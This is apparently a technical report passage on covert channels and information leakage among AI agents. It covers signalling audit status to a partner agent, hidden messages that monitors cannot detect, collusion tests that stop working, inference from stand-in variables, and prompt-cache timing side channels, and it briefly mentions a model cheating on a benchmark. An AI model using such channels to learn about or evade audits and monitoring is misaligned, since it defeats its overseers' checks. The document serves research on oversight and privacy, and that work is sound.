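A designer might settle for less than noninterference by letting A affect what B sees but scrambling the result, so that B cannot work out what A entered. Wittbold and Johnson showed in 1990 that this can fail completely. O'Neill, Clarkson and Chong, in *Information-Flow Security for Interactive Programs*, set out their example, a program that repeats four steps:

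1. It picks a bit x, either 0 or 1, in a way that B cannot predict.
2. It shows x to A.
3. A enters a bit y.
4. It shows B a 0 if x and y are the same and a 1 if they differ.

If B sees a 1, A may have entered 1 when x was 0, or 0 when x was 1. A 0 is just as ambiguous, so B learns nothing about A's input. But A sees x before choosing y, so A can copy x when there will be no audit and enter the opposite of x when there will be one.

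| Will the auditor check? | Program's bit x | A enters y | B sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 1 |

B now learns about every audit without error, although the program still hides each of A's inputs. If x is a fair coin toss, A's inputs also look like fair coin tosses whether or not there is an audit, so a monitor who read only those inputs would learn nothing about audits. O'Neill and colleagues point out that the secret itself never enters the program.

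The designer therefore has to protect A's strategy, the rule by which A uses what it has seen to choose its next input. Wittbold and Johnson's stricter condition, nondeducibility on strategies, requires that anything B might see could have occurred under any strategy of A's. The program above fails this condition because B can never see a 1 when A is signalling that there is no audit. A tester who fed in prepared inputs and checked whether B could recover them would miss the leak. To find it, the tester must let A react to what the program shows it.

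The example depends on the unpredictable bit. Clark and Hunt show in *Non-Interference for Deterministic Interactive Programs* that, for programs with no random or unpredictable steps, it is enough to consider fixed sequences of inputs. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so designers who use them can seldom rely on this result.

### Bits and value in the audit example

A designer who cannot remove a leak needs to know how large it is. The usual measure is channel capacity, the most information a channel can carry reliably, in bits per use. This measure comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. *Covert Channel Capacity* (Millen, 1987) connected it to Goguen and Meseguer's model so that analysts could measure how fast a system leaks.

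Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. If an event has probability p, the entropy of whether it happens is H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 bit for an even chance and 0 for a certainty. A message that is right with probability q in both audited and unaudited cases has a capacity of 1 − H(q) bits. As with any imperfect clue, B earns q by following the message, which gives it a share 2q − 1 of the value of information.

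| How often the message is right | Capacity in bits per case | B's expected reward | Share of the value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.50 | None |
| 60% | 0.03 | 0.60 | One fifth |
| 75% | 0.19 | 0.75 | Half |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.90 | Four fifths |
| 100% | 1 | 1.00 | All |

A message with 3% of the capacity of a perfect one thus gives B 20% of the benefit. For weak messages, the capacity is about 0.72 times the square of B's share of the benefit, so cutting the capacity to a hundredth cuts that share only to a tenth. At 0.0003 bits per case, B would still get 2% of the benefit.

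Reducing capacity also makes a system less useful. Moskowitz and Kang analyse a database in which every user must approve an update, so one user can signal to another by approving or vetoing it. The system can blur the signal by adding vetoes at random. If each of 15 users has a one-in-five chance of vetoing, their formulas give a capacity of about 0.03 bits per attempt, down from 1 bit without the noise. But with this much noise, an ordinary update takes 28 attempts on average when nobody is signalling.

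Two leaks of the same average size can do very different amounts of harm. Suppose two systems each leak an average of 64 bits of a 512-bit encryption key. The first always reveals the same 64 bits, which leaves an attacker no realistic chance of guessing the remaining 448. The second reveals the whole key one time in eight and otherwise nothing. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, recounts Geoffrey Smith's objection that the average makes the second kind of system look largely secure.

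Frequent weak hints about a yes-or-no fact can do more harm than rare complete leaks. If a message reveals for certain whether there is an audit in 19% of cases and is blank in the rest, it carries an average of 0.19 bits per case and gives B 19% of the value of knowing for certain. A message that is right 75% of the time also carries 0.19 bits per case, but it gives B 50% of that value.

Capacity is a long-run rate, so it can also fail to reflect a short message. Moskowitz and Kang describe a channel on which the first bit takes one unit of time and every later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Its capacity is zero, yet it delivers four bits without error in 15 units of time. They propose that designers also state how long a leaked message they will tolerate, how accurate it may be and how quickly it may get out.

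Official limits have not always taken into account how little must leak to do harm. The Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1985 criteria for secure computers, suggested that 100 bits per second was a high rate of leakage. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen objected that an organisation's most valuable secret is probably an encryption key. At one bit per second, a 512-bit key would leak in under nine minutes.

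Mestel proved that in deterministic interactive systems the total leak grows either in proportion to running time, which he calls dangerous, or only as the logarithm of running time, which he calls safe. In the safe case, a leak equal to the base-two logarithm of the number of steps reaches ten bits after 1,024 steps. Ten bits is a negligible part of a large file but more than enough to reveal a yes-or-no fact.

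### Strategic confinement

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) returns to Lampson's bill and supposes that the service program and its owner are strategic agents, each able to reason about what the other will understand. The customer can no longer calculate the bill herself and can only check that it looks plausible. She can still limit the leak to the capacity of one bill multiplied by the number of bills.

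An ordinary program that leaks has no reason to pick out the most damaging part of a customer's data, but a strategic one can look for the fact that would hurt her most, such as a credit score. If the program's owner can work out from general knowledge which fact that is, the bill needs to carry only the fact's value, which may be a single bit. Limiting the number of bits that leak therefore doesn't necessarily limit the harm. Schroeder de Witt calls this the strategic confinement problem.

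Others had made parts of this argument. *Information Security as Strategic (In)effectivity* observes that classical security properties specify what must not leak but not why. Researchers on quantitative information flow already measure leaks by what an attacker gains from them, as Schroeder de Witt acknowledges, claiming to add only a consequence for confinement. He also accepts that the agents could be described as merely compressing the secret with a shared codebook, but argues that they are dangerous because they choose what to keep according to the damage it will do.

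On this argument, a limit on capacity supports a conclusion about harm only if at least one of three conditions is met:

- The sender is not strategic.
- The agents lack the shared knowledge they would need to settle on a harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is lower than the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

The audit example fails the first condition if A shares B's reward and chooses its messages accordingly. It fails the second if both agents know how B is rewarded, since the audit is then the obvious fact to pass on. The third condition is too weak as worded, because keeping the capacity below the entropy rules out perfect transmission but can still allow most of the harm. An audit has an entropy of 1 bit, so a message with a capacity of 0.53 bits meets the condition and still gives B four fifths of the value of information. Elsewhere in the note, Schroeder de Witt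 asks for a channel that carries almost no information about the harmful fact, and the audit figures support this stricter requirement.

Quantitative information flow provides one limit that holds whichever fact the sender chooses. Under the miracle theorem, which Mestel describes, a message can multiply the receiver's best expected gain by at most a factor that depends only on the channel, provided the gain always lies between 0 and 1. For the audit message this factor is 2q, so a message that is right 60% of the time can raise any receiver's best expected gain by at most 20%. B's reward rises by exactly that much, from 0.5 to 0.6.

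The theorem is least helpful for the facts that Schroeder de Witt is concerned about. A perfect yes-or-no message has a factor of 2, which is enough to turn an even guess into certainty. The receiver's gain may also bear little relation to the victim's loss. Suppose one customer in a hundred has a certain diagnosis. An insurer would refuse these customers if it could identify them, but would lose money by refusing everyone. Without a leak it refuses nobody, but one accurate yes-or-no signal per customer would let it refuse everyone with the diagnosis. Because the diagnosis is rare, its entropy is only 0.08 bits per customer, so even a very narrow channel could reveal it.

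Schroeder de Witt's note makes an argument but reports no experiment of its own. It cites studies in which language models settled on the same conventions in coordination games. These studies make the assumption of shared knowledge plausible, but they don't show that models use that knowledge to leak secrets. Leaking secrets has become easier in practice, though. In Millen's account, an attacker had to plant a program that could find sensitive data, encode it and leak it slowly, and a partner program had to be running at the same time to receive it. In a team of AI agents, the sender already has the data and the receiver is already running.

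More capable AI also makes better monitors. Schroeder de Witt replies that a better monitor mainly finds and narrows channels, which helps little if a very narrow channel can do most of the damage. This reply is convincing for a fact like the audit, but not for secrets that do harm only when leaked in bulk.

### Secrets that are harmful only in bulk

Copying a one-gigabyte file, or eight billion bits, through a covert channel would take about 250 years at one bit per second, and two and a half years even at the Orange Book's 100 bits per second. If an attacker needs most of the file for it to be useful, limiting the channel's capacity limits the harm. Schroeder de Witt agrees that the classical reasoning holds when the harm is spread over many bits, and Moskowitz and Kang consider capacity a suitable measure for very long files.

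A large file may contain a password, or a single figure that a competitor would pay for, so leaking a small part of it can do harm. The designer has to ask which short fact about the data would do the most harm if it leaked, and whether the agents could identify that fact. Many variables withheld in AI systems are short. An applicant's race takes a few bits at most, and whether a task is a test takes one. The answer key to a long examination is longer, but even part of it would be useful.

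How long a fact remains true also matters. Each audit is a new secret, so A has to send a new message for each case. But if all the tasks in a session are tests, a single bit covers every decision the agent makes in that session, and A can send that bit through many unreliable messages. If B receives 101 messages about one unchanging fact, each independently right 60% of the time, and follows the majority, B will be right about 98% of the time. A limit on how much each message can leak therefore protects a lasting fact only if the number of messages is also limited.

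### The prisoners' problem

If a channel is too useful to remove but has too much capacity to be safe, the remaining option is to read the messages sent through it. In 1983 Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, illustrated the difficulty with a story about two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange messages if he can read them and they look innocent, because he hopes to deceive one of the prisoners with a forgery. The prisoners expect this and will only exchange messages whose origin they can verify. They must plan the escape in messages that the warden reads and approves. In a system of AI agents, the monitor corresponds to the warden, and A and B correspond to the prisoners.

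The problem grew out of arms control. Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls a 1978 proposal to let the Soviet Union count the American missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. The Soviet Union would have needed messages with digital signatures that the United States could not forge. Simmons realised that these signatures could carry hidden information. The earliest methods could hide only a couple of bits. Two bits would narrow a silo's location to a quarter of the field, and ten would identify it. ScienceBlogs' *Revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) reports a reader's doubts about the historical background, including the type of missile involved.

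Cryptographers have since proved that two parties can hide messages in their traffic so that no monitor with realistic computing power can detect them just by reading it. The proofs depend on known assumptions about the messages and what the two parties share. A monitor that rewrites messages is harder to defeat. According to Schroeder de Witt, no existing scheme for hiding messages has a general guarantee against deliberate alteration, although rewriting can also make legitimate messages less useful.

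Like Simmons's warden, who hoped to forge messages, overseers of AI agents sometimes pose as a fellow agent to see whether another will collude. Schroeder de Witt points out that this test stops working once agents can verify who sent a message. The note therefore puts more weight on the agents' incentives and on limiting what they can do together, so that even an undetected message cannot cause unacceptable harm. In the audit, this could mean giving B only cases where careless work would do little damage.

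## Experiments on unintended relay through messages, memory, tools and people

Unlike Simmons's prisoners, most AI agents do not set out to deceive a warden, but they can still defeat a restriction by routinely telling other agents more than those agents should know. Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often this happens. Most of them study privacy, where the withheld information is something like a patient's diagnosis. They usually give one agent a file of private facts, let it work with others, and search whatever it sends for those facts.

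### What a check of the final output misses

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) contains 1,000 tasks from healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. A typical task comes with 29 private fields, and experts judged about three of them necessary. For instance, an agent that books a medical appointment needs the patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. Each of five language models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator that delegated work to a second agent. This produced 4,979 usable pairs of runs.

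Private data can leave an agent through seven channels:

1. the final output that the user sees
2. messages between agents
3. the inputs that agents send to tools
4. the data that tools return
5. shared memory
6. logs, including records of an agent's reasoning
7. files and other lasting products of the work

El Yagoubi and colleagues measured final outputs, messages and shared memory in every run. They checked tool inputs and logs on a sample of 100 tasks per model, and covered the other two channels only in a demonstration.

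| Where forbidden data appeared | Single agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% of runs | 27.2% of runs |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Splitting the work reduced leaks in the final output, possibly because the coordinator worked from more structured instructions. But it also opened a channel that leaked in more than two thirds of runs. In 41.7% of runs, the messages or the memory contained forbidden data but the final output did not. El Yagoubi and colleagues call this the share of violations that an output check misses, but it is a share of all runs. Only 68.9% of runs leaked at all, so an output check would have missed about three fifths of the runs that leaked.

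Attacks do not explain the result, although half of the tasks included one, such as malicious instructions hidden in a document. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs without an attack and 66.3% of runs with the strongest kind of attack. A smaller test on four agent frameworks, the software that runs agents and carries information between them, found message leaks in only 28% to 35% of attack-free runs. The paper attributes the lower rate to the absence of attacks, but its full data contradict this. The rate probably depends heavily on which tasks are chosen and how the agents are set up.

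Leak rates also varied by model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in 28.1% of runs through messages and 3.3% through final outputs, while Mistral Large leaked in 96.2% and 47.5%. All five models date from 2024, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. The finding that messages leak more than final outputs is better supported, because it held for every model and in all four fields of work. *AgentSCOPE* (2026) likewise reports that, across seven models, the vast majority of violations occurred at intermediate stages, where checking the output would miss them.

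Ordinary quality testing is unlikely to reveal these leaks. According to *PrivacyFlow* (2026), most occur on steps where the agent completes its task but shares more than the recipients are authorised to know.

### Whether an internal message is a leak

The two agents in these runs belong to one system, and their messages may never reach anyone outside it, so counting every message as a leak may overstate the harm. El Yagoubi and colleagues discuss this objection and distinguish three levels of seriousness. At the first, an agent shares more than the task requires, which breaks a rule of data minimisation. At the second, the surplus data raises the risk of a later breach, for example by remaining in a log. At the third, an unauthorised party obtains the data. The researchers claim to measure the first level and the conditions for the second, and point out that European and Canadian privacy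 law can treat the first as a violation in itself.

Two features of the scoring strengthen the objection. A run counts as leaking if any one of about 26 forbidden fields appears, and the data do not show how many did. The paper also defines the forbidden data in two ways. Its formal definition exempts the fields that the task requires, but a table of definitions forbids every private field in internal messages. Under the table's definition, a coordinator would be at fault for giving a patient's name to the worker that has to book the patient's appointment.

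When a restriction limits what an agent may observe, who receives the information matters more than whether it leaves the company. The restriction fails if A mentions the audit to B, even though the information stays inside the company, but no harm follows if A mentions it to a billing agent that has no contact with B. A count of messages that ignores recipients will include many harmless ones and cannot show whether the agent that must not know has found out.

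### Adding agents to a team

In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) took the recipient into account. They reused 485 of the tasks, tracked one protected value in each, and recorded which agents received it. The same model, Qwen3-32B, carried out every task in six team structures. The smallest had the original two agents, and the others added agents that weren't permitted to see the value.

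| Team structure | Tasks in which an added agent received the value, without an attack |
|---|---|
| Coordinator and one worker | 0% |
| Coordinator and six workers | 35.3% |
| Four agents, all connected | 45.6% |
| Seven agents, all connected | 44.1% |
| Ten agents, all connected | 44.7% |
| Seven agents in a three-level hierarchy | 49.9% |

The first figure is zero by construction, since a team with no added agents cannot leak to them. With an attacker inside the system, the figure for the hierarchy rose to 52.2%. The share of tasks with a leak anywhere stayed between 60.6% and 62.8% in all six structures. Enlarging the team barely changed how often the value leaked, but it changed who received it. The number of agents mattered little once they could all talk to one another.

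The absolute levels deserve some caution because Ogundoyin and Ikram also report that the value reached some unauthorised recipient in 84% to 86% of tasks, which by their definitions should not exceed the share of tasks with a leak anywhere. The comparison between structures is more dependable than either level, but it assumes that no added agent is authorised to receive the value. A real designer might authorise some of them.

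These runs tracked a single value, so they are closer to the audit example than a search for any of 26 fields is. Suppose B learns of half the audits this way and hears nothing about the other cases. If B is careful when it hears of an audit and quick otherwise, it earns 0.75 on average. B then gets half of the value of information, even though its partner was not trying to help.

Other models gave very different rates. In the five larger structures, an added agent received the value in 9% to 12% of tasks with Gemini 3.7 Flash and in 57% to 66% with GPT-5-mini. In the hierarchy, Gemini forwarded identifiers such as phone and account numbers in fewer than 4% of tasks, but it forwarded confidential strategy in 28% and criminal history in 64%. News of an audit is descriptive information, like strategy and criminal history, so a model that has learned to withhold account numbers may not have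 learned to withhold the fact that a case will be checked.

Leaks also depended on the type of turn. When one agent asked another to confirm or deny a specific value, the protected value leaked in 25.9% of turns. The figure was below 3% for every other type of turn, including handovers and explanations. An agent that has already guessed a withheld fact may therefore be able to verify it by asking another agent.

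### How far a fact travels

The choice of framework made the largest difference to leakage. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran the 485 tasks on eight frameworks with the same model and prompts. Leakage ranged from 0.29% with Google's Agent Development Kit to 43.38% with AutoGen. Four frameworks had rates above 21%, and the other four had rates below 0.7%. These rates count individual events, such as one message or one tool call, so they are not comparable with the 61% figure, which counts tasks. Some agents garbled the values they passed on, but the frameworks still fell into the same two groups when the analysis included only exact values.

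How a framework carries information may partly explain this. In the seven-agent hierarchy, the agent that first read the value could sometimes reach an added agent directly and sometimes only through other agents. With AutoGen, where each agent has to restate the value in its own message, the value reached an added agent in 34.0% of the direct cases but only 2.8% of the indirect ones. With LangGraph, which keeps a shared record that later agents can read, the rates were 55.9% and 60.3%. Ogundoyin and Ikram caution that other differences between the frameworks may also contribute.

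*Topology Matters* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of distance in more detail, using teams of four to six agents connected in one of six network shapes. One agent held a synthetic document with personal details, and the team answered a question that did not require those details. Another agent had instructions to gather information, on the pretext that the task needed it. Models often refused when the instructions openly told them to steal the data. The relay was therefore partly prompted, but the agents in between had been told only to cooperate.

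With Llama 3.1 70B and six agents, the seeker recovered 25.3% of the details when everyone could talk to everyone, and 13.0% when the agents formed a chain. When the document was at one end of the chain, recovery fell with each step away from it:

| Steps between the document and the seeker | Details recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

Most of the leakage happened in the first three of ten rounds, so ending a conversation early would have prevented little. Dates and places leaked most, names rarely, and official identity numbers almost never. With GPT-4o, recovery averaged between 1% and 5% in every shape, and the differences between shapes were often no larger than the variation between repeated runs. A designer can lengthen the path between A and B as a precaution, but the benefit depends on the model and disappears if both agents read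 the same record.

### Agents that know what they must not say

In some of these experiments, nobody told the agents which facts were secret. *MAGPIE* (Juneja, Pasupulati and colleagues, 2025) tested whether instructing agents to keep certain facts secret would prevent leaks, using 200 negotiations among three to seven agents. Each agent represents someone with private information that bears on the deal. In one negotiation about renewable energy, a commissioner must conceal a planned data centre, but tells another negotiator that a "new mega project" is coming.

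Explicit instructions gave each agent a list of the items it must not disclose and the penalties for disclosing them, while implicit instructions left it to work out what was sensitive. GPT-5 then read each transcript and judged whether the private items could be inferred from it.

| Model | Leaked under implicit instructions | Leaked under explicit instructions | Leaked in full under explicit instructions |
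|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.1% | 25.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 35.7% | 31.6% | 10.1% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.5% | 32.5% | 10.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 56.0% | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| GPT-4 | 61.4% | 56.0% | 8.0% |

The paper's abstract gives 35.1% as GPT-5's leak rate under explicit instructions, but that figure is from the implicit condition. The explicit instruction helped GPT-5 most, but a quarter of the private items still leaked at least in part.

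Most of these leaks were hints. A hint may do little damage when the secret is complicated, but even an unreliable hint about a yes-or-no fact such as the audit can help B a lot. The agents also had a reason to give hints, because Juneja and colleagues designed the negotiations so that a solution exists if everyone's private information is known. Task-completion scores tended to rise with leakage. Some of the disclosures may therefore be closer to signalling than to carelessness, but the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Withholding information did not lead to success either. Claude Opus 4.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never reached an agreement that all parties accepted, and under explicit instructions GPT-4 did so in only 9.2% of negotiations.

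An instruction may also reduce leaks in final outputs but barely reduce them in other channels. In a test without attacks, El Yagoubi and colleagues told agents to protect privacy, and leaks in final outputs fell from 48% to 19%, while leaks in messages and memory fell only from 31% to 29%. A developer who checked only the final outputs would have overestimated how well the instruction worked.

### Shared memory

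Shared memory can carry a fact beyond the agents in a conversation, to an agent that starts work weeks later or to another user's agent. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in a research group. An agent helps one scientist with crystallography experiments and saves the methods that worked in a shared set of notes. A colleague later asks what the group is doing, and the agent's summary of the notes reveals the first scientist's unpublished work. The agent saved the notes to improve its own performance and had no way to mark them as private.

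Relay through memory has been measured less often than relay through messages. In El Yagoubi and colleagues' experiments, every run that leaked data into memory also leaked data in a message or the final output, so checking memory as well would not have identified any more leaking runs. But their benchmark consists of separate tasks, so it cannot show what another user might retrieve later. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, an experiment with synthetic users in which one user's data reached another because the system searched a shared store. Giving each user a separate store prevented this, as did checking who owned an entry before using it.

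Switching off an agent's memory feature does not always stop the relay. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* also describes agents that were instructed to pursue harmful goals and could save those goals for a later agent. When the experimenters switched off the memory feature, some of the agents passed the goals on through shared files. Unlike the research assistant, these agents did so deliberately, but a careless agent can leave notes in the same files.

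### Tools that return withheld knowledge

A search tool can supply information that a designer has withheld from a model, even if the designer removed it from the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch on text filtered to remove biology that could help someone make a weapon. Most of the resulting ignorance persisted through 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) on the missing subject.

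The researchers then gave the models 1,000 multiple-choice questions drawn from the summaries of biology papers. In one version the model saw only the question, and in the other it also saw the summary that contained the answer. With the summary, both the filtered models and models trained on unfiltered text performed well. A single passage gave the filtered models the knowledge they needed for one question, although extensive retraining had struggled to restore such knowledge in general. The result shows that a model can use missing knowledge when it is returned, but because the researchers supplied the passage, it does not show that a model would look for it.

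Filtering training data removes general knowledge from the model, so the knowledge is missing in every conversation until someone supplies it. Restricting observations hides a fact about the current case, such as whether the auditor will check it. Filtering cannot remove that fact, because no training text contains it. B also already understands what an audit is and how to respond to one, so it needs only a single bit, whether this case will be checked, to act.

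The consequences of a leak differ too. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find dangerous information, a person could use the tool directly, so the model adds little to the danger. In the audit, a leak matters even if a person could have looked up the auditor's calendar, because the designer is concerned about how B will behave. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest that, because filtered knowledge is easy to restore, a company could connect a filtered model to a restricted database only when it serves trusted users. Safety would then depend on controlling access to the database, much as it depends on controlling access to a withheld observation.

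In the 100-task sample, agents also sent forbidden data to tools in 62% to 86% of tasks, depending on the model, but put almost none of it in their final answers. This matters for privacy if an outside company runs the tool, but the data seldom reaches another agent this way. Ogundoyin and Ikram found that 95.8% of tool inputs crossed no boundary between agents, and that the rest reached another agent that later read shared memory. A tool that stores its inputs where B can read them would be an exception, and is worth looking for.

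### People who tell an agent

A person can defeat a restriction with one sentence, for example if a supervisor asks B to take special care because the auditor is coming. A tester might also paste an internal note into a prompt. None of these experiments measured how often people do this. El Yagoubi and colleagues mention human involvement only as a topic for future work, and in the negotiations by Juneja and colleagues, software agents take the place of the people they represent.

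The nearest evidence concerns users who reveal things about themselves. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* describes a finding that agents repeat or assume personal details about a user, and that this wording prompts the user to reply with information that strengthens the stored profile. The survey doesn't report how often this happens. Agents gave away a protected value far more often when another agent asked them to confirm it, but it is unknown whether people respond the same way.

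More is known about what can happen once an agent has been told. In peralice's experiment, one line about a benchmark made Claude Fable 5.2 cheat far less often. But it isn't known how often people reveal such facts to an agent by accident. If supervisors mentioned one audit in ten to B, its average reward would rise only from 0.5 to 0.55. A developer can estimate the rate for a particular system by searching the instructions and replies people send to the restricted agent, as the privacy researchers did with messages between agents.

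## Experiments on inference from correlated data, combined answers and timing

In the relay experiments, a message, file or tool contained the withheld fact. An agent can also infer a fact that is never stated, using information correlated with it. That information may come from permitted inputs, the answers of several other agents, or by-products of a shared service, such as its response time.

### Stand-in variables

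A stand-in variable is a permitted input that predicts a withheld one, as high school predicted race in the grade example. Fairness researchers call deleting only the sensitive attribute "fairness through unawareness". This fails when stand-ins remain, and an agent can combine several weak ones into a good prediction.

In the audit example, audited cases tend to come from large clients and arrive late. Suppose they also tend to have long files. Client size correctly indicates whether a case is audited 80% of the time, and arrival time and file length each do so 70% of the time. These rates are the same for audited and unaudited cases, and the clues are otherwise unrelated. B again earns 1 for matching its effort to the case.

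| What B sees | B's best average reward | Share of the value of information |
|---|---|---|
| No clues | 0.50 | None |
| Client size | 0.80 | 60% |
| Client size, arrival time and file length | 0.83 | 65% |
| Arrival time and file length | 0.70 | 40% |
| Five clues that are each right 70% of the time | 0.84 | 67% |

If the designer removes client size, the best of the three clues, B still gets two fifths of the value of knowing about the audit. Checking inputs one at a time can also miss clues that are more useful together. A designer who removed every input that was right more than 75% of the time would keep all five clues in the last row, which together help B more than client size does. Combining real clues usually helps less than this because they overlap. For example, large clients may also send long files.

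Language models are good at combining weak clues. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to infer personal attributes from ordinary posts. On synthetic profiles, three methods inferred attributes such as income, occupation and place of birth correctly 87% to 89% of the time. The researchers also tested the Reddit histories of 208 real people, after filtering out comments in which people directly disclosed their age or sex. Their own method was right about age for 80.8% of these people and about sex for 88.5%. A simpler method, which gave the model a person's whole history at once, scored 92.1% for the two attributes together. Filtering out the direct statements therefore left most of the information in place, even allowing for the lenient scoring, which counted an age range as correct if it contained the true age, and for the fact that always guessing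 the more common sex would be right at least half the time.

The clues were concentrated in a few posts. The system cited about 3% of a typical user's posts as evidence for its prediction. GPT-4o inferred 51.9% of the attributes from the cited posts alone, compared with 7.5% from the same number of random posts. Removing the cited posts also reduced accuracy much more than removing random ones. This suggests a designer could hide an attribute fairly well by editing a small part of the data, but Khan and colleagues caution that other posts may contain the same information. In the audit example, too, two useful clues remained after the best one was removed.

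Deleting names from records has the same weakness. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an agent internet access and pseudonymous profiles or conversations. The agent identified users of the forum Hacker News and participants in interviews run by Anthropic with high precision. The same work would have taken a human investigator hours.

An agent that infers a restricted attribute from correlated data can be wrong about people who are not typical. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models misjudged the ages of writers whose style did not fit their recorded age. The study used only three texts, too few to show how often this happens. The restriction fails even when the inference is wrong. An agent that treats formal writers as older is still basing its decisions on perceived age, and its mistakes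 affect people who don't fit the pattern.

### Harmless answers that combine into a secret

Two facts that are useless separately can reveal restricted information when combined. Suppose the auditor tosses a coin each week to decide whether to check the odd-numbered or the even-numbered cases. A planning agent mentions that the odd-numbered cases will be checked this week, and another agent tells B the number of B's case. With only one of these facts, B still earns 0.5, but with both it always knows whether its case will be audited and earns 1. A reviewer who judged each message separately would let both through.

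Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, tested how well language models guard against inferences from combined data. They built 119 scenarios in which several agents each held one table of harmless facts. In one example, separate tables link customers to names, to purchases and to insurance claims. No single table shows that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is checking himself for one, but someone who combines the tables can work it out.

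A questioning agent, always run on the model Qwen3-32B, put questions to the other agents one at a time. In some scenarios it was after a sensitive fact, and in others it needed to combine answers for a harmless purpose. The agents that held the tables could answer or refuse. Patil and colleagues tried six defences:

- step-by-step reasoning about each question
- the same reasoning with a list of sensitive combinations
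- reasoning with both the list and a record of earlier questions
- an estimate of what the questioner already knows and is trying to find out
- several votes by one agent, any of which can block the answer
- a vote among all the agents, which share their records of questions and answers, where any one agent can block

Each cell below gives the share of sensitive scenarios in which the questioner failed, followed by the share of harmless ones in which it succeeded.

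| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| With list | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| With list and earlier questions | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Estimate of the questioner's aims | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Several votes by one agent | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
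| Vote among all agents | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

Patil and colleagues summarise the results by saying that step-by-step reasoning blocked only 31% to 39% of the sensitive reconstructions. That range applies to Qwen and Gemini, while GPT-5 blocked 70.5% with the same defence. Ogundoyin and Ikram repeat the 31% to 39% range without naming the models.

The low figures may overstate how much Qwen and Gemini blocked, because a scenario counts as blocked whenever the questioner fails, for any reason. With step-by-step reasoning alone, Qwen let the questioner succeed in 68.9% of both sensitive and harmless scenarios. Gemini's rate was 65.9% for both. Neither model distinguished dangerous combinations from innocent ones, and some of the apparent blocks were probably ordinary failures to complete a chain of questions.

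The stronger defences did distinguish sensitive requests from harmless ones, but they usually made harmless requests succeed less often. When Gemini estimated the questioner's aims, it stopped nearly all sensitive reconstructions, but the success rate for harmless requests fell by 13 percentage points. With GPT-5, a list of sensitive combinations and a record of earlier questions raised the blocking rate to 92.1%, and harmless requests succeeded as often as before. The list helps only if the designer anticipated the sensitive combination.

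The researchers also gave the questioner a correct plan for finding each fact. They regard the leak rates as an approximate upper limit, because a real attacker would have to discover the plan. But a more capable questioner than Qwen3-32B might carry out the same plan more successfully.

### Timing in shared services

A side channel is an unintended by-product of a system that reveals information. Response time is a common example. To save money and time, a language-model service can store its intermediate work on a prompt in a prompt cache and reuse it for later prompts that begin with the same text. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) found that, on one standard server, responses to cached prompts took 0.22 times as long as responses to uncached ones. If customers share a cache, one customer can infer from an unusually fast reply that another has recently sent the same opening text.

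In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 API providers in September and October 2024. They detected caching at eight and caches shared between all customers at seven. The tests' average precision in telling cached from uncached prompts was mostly around 0.8, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. After the researchers reported the problem, at least five providers made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or documenting their policies.

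The researchers could not reconstruct other people's prompts in practice. The leak mainly lets someone check a guess, which helps little with a long unknown document but may be enough to learn a yes-or-no fact. If A sends a standard instruction only for audited cases, evidence that someone recently sent it would reveal the audit.

Later measurements show how much the accuracy of timing attacks depends on server traffic. In *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, Abu Bakar (2026) measured the timing signal on a server that was also handling real users' requests. Under ordinary traffic, the signal separated cached from uncached prompts with an AUROC of 0.650. The AUROC fell to 0.531, close to chance, when added requests overlapped with about 61% of the measurement time, then rose to 0.574 when the overlap was complete. Tests on quiet systems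 can therefore exaggerate what an attacker would learn. Abu Bakar does not claim that a busy server is a defence, and a designer cannot count on the server staying busy.

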